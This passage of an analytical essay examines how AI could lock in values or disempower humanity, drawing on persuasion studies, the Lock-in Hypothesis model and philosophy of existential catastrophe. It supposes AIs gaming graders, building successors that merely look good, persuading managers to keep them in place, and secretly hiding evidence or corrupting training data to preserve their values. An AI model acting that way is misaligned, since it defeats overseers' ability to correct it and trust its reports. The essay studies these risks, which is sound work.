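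The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people's opinions 6 points further. After the debaters spent two four-hour sessions studying the AI that beat them, its lead was 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed.

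The AI seems to have won by making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. A speaker's total number of claims predicted their persuasiveness better than their number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a speaker was making things up. When people could give away part of a £1 bonus, talking to the AI also raised donations to Save the Children by about 21p on average, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

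The most important result for lock-in, though, is that the AI's effect on people's opinions wore off quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. So a single conversation with an AI doesn't lock in people's beliefs. An adviser that people consult every day might have a more lasting effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

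The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade. An AI that cared only about its scores would have no opinion to spread. It might still help to keep itself in place if a manager asked it to write the case for and against bringing back human buyers. If she liked the case against, the AI would have a strong reason to make that case well, and few of her staff could rebut it. In politics, people on both sides could use equally persuasive AIs, and the effects might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even then, the companies that build the AIs could favor one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

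Beliefs could also become fixed without any persuasion. Suppose a buyer suspects that a supplier is unreliable and mentions it to the purchasing AI. The AI adopts the suspicion and repeats it in a report. The buyer reads the report, takes it for a second opinion and becomes more confident. She tells the AI so, and it becomes more confident too, even though neither has learned anything new about the supplier.

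Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turned this process into a mathematical model. One AI and N − 1 people are trying to estimate some quantity, and each person keeps making independent, slightly inaccurate measurements of it. The AI learns from everyone's beliefs and reports back a combined belief. Let λ<sub>1</sub> be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief and λ<sub>2</sub> the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group is certain never to settle on the truth if

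(N − 1) × λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> > 1.

Below this threshold, new measurements eventually correct everyone's mistakes. Above it, the group recounts its old beliefs faster than it gathers new evidence. For example, if there are 100 people and both weights are 0.09, the number of people times the two weights is 0.81, and the group finds the truth. If both weights are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and the group grows more and more confident in something false.

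How easily lock-in happens in this model depends on how the weights change as the group grows. If the AI averaged the views of 100 people, giving each a weight of 0.01, the product would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. People can also check facts in other ways, and AIs can learn from sources other than people's opinions.

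The team also simulated the process with 100 AI agents, each playing a person with an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum. In every round, the agents consulted an "authority", which was another AI summarising their own opinions. On all four topics, the agents' opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. However, the agents received no new evidence, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority.

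Finally, Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the process in about 838,000 real conversations between 167,062 users and early versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were, and whether the trend turned downwards when a new version arrived. Most other influences change smoothly, so a sudden downturn on that date would suggest the model caused it.

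On their main measure, the trend did bend downwards at all three updates they could study. The long-run results were less clear. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why variety fell. Even a real fall wouldn't show that people had come to believe anything false, or that they couldn't change their minds later.

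### AIs that administer old rules

A country might have AIs award public contracts and tell them always to choose the lowest bid. Thirty years later, most citizens might want the AIs to consider pollution too. If the AIs would apply a new rule as readily as the old one, people would only need to agree on it. Agreeing could be difficult if nobody outside the system understood how thousands of related rules fit together, but the AIs could help draft the change.

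Changing the rule would be much harder if the founders had also told the AIs to protect it from later governments. The AIs would then refuse to change it, as instructed. Whether this counts as open defection depends on whether the AIs serve the founders or the citizens now alive. The citizens would probably feel that the AIs had turned on them, but they could face this problem even with AIs that were perfectly aligned with the founders.

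People might give such instructions for various reasons. Forethought notes that some authoritarian rulers seem to have wanted lasting influence over the future. A libertarian group might want permanent limits on interference with individual freedom, and almost everyone might agree to a permanent ban on some terrible weapon. If AI made events move very fast, leaders might also want a more rigid order just to keep their power and stay safe for the rest of their lives.

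This route has the least evidence, because nobody has yet put AIs permanently in charge of a constitution. Written rules have lasted for centuries, but each generation of judges and priests has reinterpreted them. AIs that remembered exactly what the founders meant could remove that flexibility. Misaligned AIs might do so less reliably than aligned ones. If they wanted high scores, they would have a reason to interpret the old rules however their current graders liked, so the interpretation would change with the graders' preferences.

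### Does lock-in need an AI that wants it?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists value lock-in and growing dependence on AI among the risks that can arise even if no single AI behaves badly. This fits the purchasing AI, which pursues a high score for this month's work and gains nothing if its successor also pursues high scores or if buyers in 2060 still prize quick savings. If such an AI contributed to lock-in, it would be by accident or because people had chosen to use it that way.

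The AI's indifference makes its influence much easier to reverse while people can still notice a problem and act on it. Developers who discover that a new model has inherited a bad habit can retrain it, and the AI that passed the habit on has no reason to hide the evidence or corrupt the new training data. An AI that wanted its values to survive would have a reason to do both, and would have to do them secretly if it was never to defect openly. People need tests and monitors that such an AI can't fool, but with an indifferent AI they mainly need to keep checking for problems and stay skilled enough to understand what they find.

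Once people have lost that skill, it matters much less whether the AI is indifferent. A company with no buyers left, for example, can't take the work back even if its AI would step aside at once. An indifferent AI won't stop people from recovering their influence, but it won't warn them that they are losing it either, unless warnings earn high scores.

A goal limited to the current task also offers less protection when that task is to build the next AI. An AI that wants high scores for this work doesn't need its successor to share its values, but it has a reason to build one that looks good to the graders. This could select for the same habit of seeking apparent success in every generation, renewing an inherited trait that would otherwise fade. People could still break the cycle if they could measure something other than appearances and judge the successor on that.

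An AI without long-term goals might even suit someone who has them, such as a ruler who wants his values to last forever. He would find it hard to work with an AI with its own plans, but could safely use one that cared only about doing today's job to his satisfaction.

### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit's example of the British kings suggests what such a loss of influence might look like once complete. The King must still formally approve every new law, but no monarch has refused since 1708, and he could hardly do so now. People whose AIs had run everything for a century might similarly keep the right to give any order but have no realistic prospect of using it.

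But the bloodshed behind this arrangement began long before Charles I was executed. The historical study *Charles I* recounts how King John's rule led to a civil war and to Magna Carta, which limited the king's right to raise taxes by decree. Parliament later traced several of its powers to Magna Carta. Brewminate's *King Charles I* describes how Parliament and the crown went to war in 1642. The republic that followed Charles's execution in 1649 lasted little more than a decade before the monarchy returned. James II lost his throne in 1688 after trying to recover some of the crown's old power, and his replacement accepted tighter limits.

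So Britain's kings gave up power quietly only after several fights had settled who would win the next one. Their history is good evidence that a ruler can remain powerless for centuries while keeping all his titles, but poor evidence that he would become powerless without a struggle. The people who took power from the kings also wanted it badly and were willing to kill for it. A contented AI that never defected would do neither, so something else would have to deter people from taking back control, as the threat of revolution did in Britain. Fear of bankruptcy might be enough. It could deter a company from dismissing its AI as effectively as fear of execution deterred a king from defying Parliament.

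People could overthrow even a well-entrenched monarchy, though with terrible suffering, because armies could change sides. If AIs had replaced the soldiers, even a revolution might no longer work in some later century.

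## Would it be a catastrophe if people still lived well?

A society could permanently lose its influence and still be a pleasant place to live. For example, AIs could run the economy and the government, with no realistic way for people to take back control, while everyone has good food, good doctors and plenty of free time. Someone who looked only at how people were doing would see nothing wrong, but someone who cared mainly about what humanity might have achieved over the next million years might think it almost as bad as extinction.

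### What counts as an existential catastrophe?

The standard definitions of existential catastrophe count the loss of humanity's potential, so an outcome can qualify even if nobody dies. As *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recounts, Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition covered outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He later specified that he meant potential "for desirable future development". In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

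Ord distinguishes extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but has "little or no value". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on dystopias applies the word to any civilisation that lacks most of the value it could have had, including one that most of its inhabitants want. People who live comfortably but have no power could be in a dystopia by this definition. Suppose everyone permanently enjoyed the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much total happiness as possible, might call this a dystopia because a world designed for happiness could contain enormously more. Kulveit and colleagues similarly describe relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, as an "enormous loss of human potential".

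In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control*, an extract from his book that Nautilus published in 2020, Ord gives two fictional examples of failed attempts to build a utopia with AI: the shallow pleasure of *Brave New World*, and the robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, who protect people so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. Ord considers even these close to best cases, because they assume the developers were at least trying to give the AI human values.

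*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate category from extinction and irreversible collapse. In this category, humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over the course of civilisation and any realistic way to restore it, though people may remain healthy and rich. To have meaningful influence, people need institutions through which they can shape important goals, challenge decisions and change how AIs operate, but they don't need to supervise every machine. Depending on AI doesn't by itself count as permanent disempowerment, and neither does failing to regain control by a particular date. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain why humanity would have no realistic way to recover.

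A risk assessment that considers only disasters would miss this outcome. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI disaster and a 20% chance that people never recover if it happens, which gives a 2% chance of permanent loss. Suppose that without a disaster, people have a 5% chance of gradually losing their influence for good. This adds 4.5 percentage points (0.9 × 0.05), more than twice the risk of permanent loss from disasters. These numbers are only illustrative, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't offer their own estimates. They accept that calling the outcome existential involves a moral judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

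### How much does humanity have to lose?

"Potential" is hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) considers defining it as the best future that is still possible. She then imagines a world dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. Under this definition, the dictatorship hardly changes humanity's potential, because the best future is still possible, yet it surely ought to count as a catastrophe.

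Greaves therefore prefers to measure expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. On this measure, an event is an existential catastrophe if it removes a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where immediate, painless extinction counts as losing all of it.

Suppose a future under human control is worth 100 and a comfortable future without it is worth 5. If people have lost control and have a 1% chance of regaining it, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. They have lost about 94% of the future's expected value, even though they could still regain control.

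The same definition can support the optimists' view. It compares the comfortable future with what people would probably have achieved, which may be far below the best they could have done. If people in control would have wasted most of their opportunities and reached only 8, a future worth 5 loses only 37.5% of that value. Greaves doesn't say exactly how large a fraction must be lost to meet the definition.

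A catastrophe of this kind can happen gradually. One definition Greaves considers compares the expected value of the future at two times. If people lose 3% of the remaining value every year, no single year looks catastrophic, but about 95% is gone after a century.

People may also discover the loss long after it happens. Greaves discusses a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. Finding evidence of this would be terrible news, but the catastrophe would have happened when the dictatorship became permanent. In the same way, a country that tried and failed in 2090 to take its decisions back from AIs might have lost them in 2060.

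Some people think these definitions stretch the word "existential" too far. In *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, an online debate, one participant imagines that people keep the Solar System but lose the chance to settle many of the 4 billion galaxies within reach. He says this might not count as "doom" but falls well within Bostrom's definition. Another finds it absurd to group everyone's violent death with the loss of resources that nobody has or counts on. The dispute is partly about a word, but the choice of definition also affects priorities. *Existential risk is badly named* argues that most ethical views would prioritize preventing extinction, while the case for preventing other losses of potential depends more on one's ethical view.

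### Living well at an AI's discretion

Many people would judge the future by the welfare of those living in it. By this standard, people who live comfortably but have no influence have not suffered a catastrophe, and they may be much better off than people are today. Person-affecting views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, tend to support this verdict. If a galaxy stays unsettled, the people who might have lived there never exist, so they are not harmed.

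Even someone who cares only about welfare has a reason to want influence, because it helps people protect what they have. Suppose AIs treat people well, but each year there is a 1% chance that this ends and people can do nothing about it. The chance that it ends within 50 years is then about 39%. Kulveit and colleagues argue that permanent disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, partly because people need substantial resources to flourish.

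The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks being at someone's mercy is an injury in itself. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere in their choices at will. A slave whose kind master never gives him an order is still unfree, because the master could start at any time. The slave has to watch the master's moods and stay on his good side. A law can restrict people without dominating them if they control the law.

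By Pettit's standard, people would be unfree if they had no way to stop the AI, even if it served them perfectly for a century. They would be unfree even if the AI were willing to hand back control whenever they asked, just as slaves are unfree even if a kind master might free any of them who asked. People would need a way to make the AI hand back control if it refused.

It may be hard to say who the master is, however. If thousands of AIs each do a small job and none could change the overall result, a critic might say that people are no more dominated than if they lived in a harsh climate. But an AI that decides whether a woman gets a loan or an operation can interfere in her life in a way that the weather can't. If she can't challenge its decisions, she is at its mercy, even if no single AI rules humanity.

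Pettit's standard identifies an injury but gives no way to weigh it against other things. Many people would accept some domination in return for a cure for cancer, but they might be less willing to accept it on behalf of everyone who will ever live.

### The arithmetic of shares

For someone who cares about the long-run future, a misaligned AI with a small, fixed goal would cause little loss. The Milky Way contains over 100 billion stars, so if the AI took one star system and left people the rest, they would lose at most 0.000000001% of the galaxy. They would lose nearly all of it if the AI left them only one star system.

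People could be equally comfortable in both cases, since the Sun alone gives off far more energy than people use today. But the reassuring case depends on the amount the AI wants staying fixed. If the AI's holdings doubled every 100,000 years, they would grow from one star system to 100 billion in less than 4 million years.

How much value people lose also depends on what the AIs do with their share. Let *h* be the fraction of resources that people actually direct, rather than just own on paper. Let *q* be the value that AIs create with a given amount of resources, as a fraction of what people would have created with it. If value is proportional to resources, the fraction of the future's value that is lost is

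(1 − h) × (1 − q).

| Share that people direct | Loss if AIs create nothing of value (q = 0) | Loss if AIs create half as much as people would (q = 0.5) | Loss if AIs create just as much (q = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 0.5% | None |
| 10% | 90% | 45% | None |
| 1% | 99% | 49.5% | None |

Relative disempowerment therefore removes nearly all the value of the long-run future only if AIs make very poor use of what they control. A galaxy full of paperclips would presumably be worthless. AIs with roughly human values might do much better, while AIs that created vast amounts of suffering could make *q* negative and the future worse than no future at all.

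Many people would also reject the assumption that value is proportional to resources. They might think that ten billion flourishing people are a great achievement, and that a trillion more would add much less than a hundred times as much. If a future in which people use *n* star systems is worth n/(n + 1), the same formula as for the paperclips earlier, the first star system provides half of all possible value. People who kept only 1% of the galaxy would still have a billion star systems and would lose practically none of the possible value. Someone with this view would have little reason to regret losing the rest of the galaxy, but good reason to worry about who directed the first few star systems.

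### Do the AIs' own interests count?

An impartial standard might also count what happens to the AIs. *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord saying that his definition isn't meant to exclude other animals or successors to *Homo sapiens*. Greaves argues that if AIs replaced people as the dominant beings on Earth, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the AIs shared the two features she thinks make people special, intelligence and a high capacity for well-being. Even AIs without feelings might avoid a catastrophe if they created many other beings with good lives.

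Bostrom describes a future that would fail this test, in which a technologically advanced society is more intricate than any today but nobody in it is conscious. On most theories of well-being, its prosperity would benefit nobody. People watching the takeover might not realise that the AIs weren't conscious, because the AIs could insist that they were.

If AIs have interests, human rule could be bad for some of them. An AI that wanted only high scores might need almost no resources to do well, but developers who gave it those scores while keeping the power to delete it would resemble Pettit's kind master. The arrangement that is safest for people might therefore wrong the AIs. A bargain that let each side pursue its own values might be fairer to both.

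Someone can care about AIs and still refuse to treat people as replaceable. Most parents are glad when other families' children do well, but wouldn't accept this as compensation for losing their own. Greaves's claim is about the impartial point of view, and she grants that people may also have a special concern for humans.

### Four ways it could end

The table applies these standards to four possible futures, all of them permanent. The column on the long-run future leaves out the AIs' own welfare.

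| End state | Welfare of people alive | Freedom from domination | Long-run future | If AIs' interests count too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI is content with a small fixed share, and people rule | Can be good | No AI dominates people, though some people may dominate others | Almost nothing lost | Good if the AIs do well on their share, bad if people mistreat them |
| People are prosperous but have no influence | Good while it lasts | A serious injury, however kind the AIs are | Nearly everything lost if AIs create little of value | Possibly very good if the AIs are conscious and flourish |
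| People rule in name, but mediocre values are locked in | Probably tolerable, and good for some | An injury, because nobody alive can change the rules | A large loss, depending on how mediocre the values are | Potentially terrible if the fixed values ignore AIs |
| People can't meet their basic needs | A catastrophe | A serious injury | Nearly everything lost if AIs create little of value | Bad for people, though a view that simply adds up welfare might still call it good |

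The standards come closest to agreeing about an AI that is content with a small share, since only concern for the AIs themselves gives much reason to object. They also mostly agree that it would be a catastrophe if people couldn't feed themselves. Someone who judged outcomes only by total welfare could disagree if enough AIs flourished, but many people would see that as a reason to reject that standard.

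Two people could agree on every fact about a future in which humans are prosperous but have no influence, and still disagree about whether to prevent it. Suppose a policy would reduce the chance of mass destitution by one percentage point but raise the chance of comfortable disempowerment by ten. Someone who cared only about the welfare of people alive would favour it. Someone who cared about the long-run future, and expected AIs to create nothing of value, would see both outcomes as an almost total loss, so to them the policy would raise the chance of catastrophe by nine points.

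The harm from locking in mediocre values is easy to underrate because people would still hold office. A world that had permanently fixed the values common among European governments in 1750, for example, would still have slavery. If the locked-in values achieved 60% of what people would have achieved had they been able to keep changing their minds, the loss would be 40%. If AIs instead directed 99% of resources and used them 80% as well as people would have, the loss would be only about 20%. By the long-run standard, human rule in name could therefore be worse than rule by fairly decent AIs.

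### Don't most people lack influence already?

A farmer in a poor dictatorship has no say in how her country is run, and a voter in a large democracy will almost certainly never decide a national election. If most people have so little influence now, they may seem to have little to lose.

One answer is that if 8 billion people each held an equal share of humanity's influence and lost it, each would lose little, but humanity would lose all its influence. Ord observes in the *Nautilus* extract that humanity controls its own fate, while chimpanzees and blackbirds do not. But the farmer has almost no part in that control, and may not care whether the distant ruler who ignores her is human.

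A better answer is that people can contest influence held by other people. British women couldn't vote in parliamentary elections until 1918, or on the same terms as men until 1928. They won the vote from men whom they could argue with, embarrass and refuse to help. A group with no influence today may therefore have a valuable chance of gaining some. If that chance is 5% each decade, it adds up to about 40% over a century. Kulveit and colleagues add that even the worst past regimes relied on people, which left those people some influence. On this argument, a group without influence would lose its chance of gaining any if no humans held it, because there would be nobody to win it from.

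But people can already be trapped by a system that nobody controls. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry describes a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander in which everyone in a society must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. They all hate the system, and no ruler keeps it going. They could still end it if they all agreed to stop, because they are the ones who enforce it. If AIs enforced the rules and people couldn't overpower them, even unanimous agreement might not end the system.

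A person can also hold influence that no one else can contest. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers and no need for human workers could ignore the farmer forever, and the fact that he was human would not comfort her. A contented AI might be easier to remove from power than such a ruler, if it would step aside as soon as people agreed to ask.

The reply is right that people need to be able to contest influence, but it puts too much weight on whether a human holds it. People without influence can hope to gain some when those who have it need their help, fear their resistance or might listen to them. Human rulers have usually met at least one of these conditions, but AIs, or a ruler whom AIs protect, might meet none of them.

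The objection is still right that many people would lose only a chance of influence they don't yet have. The farmer might gladly give up a 40% chance of a political voice within a century in return for reliable medicine for her children. That would be hard to call unreasonable, but she would also be giving up her descendants' chance, and they could never reverse her choice.
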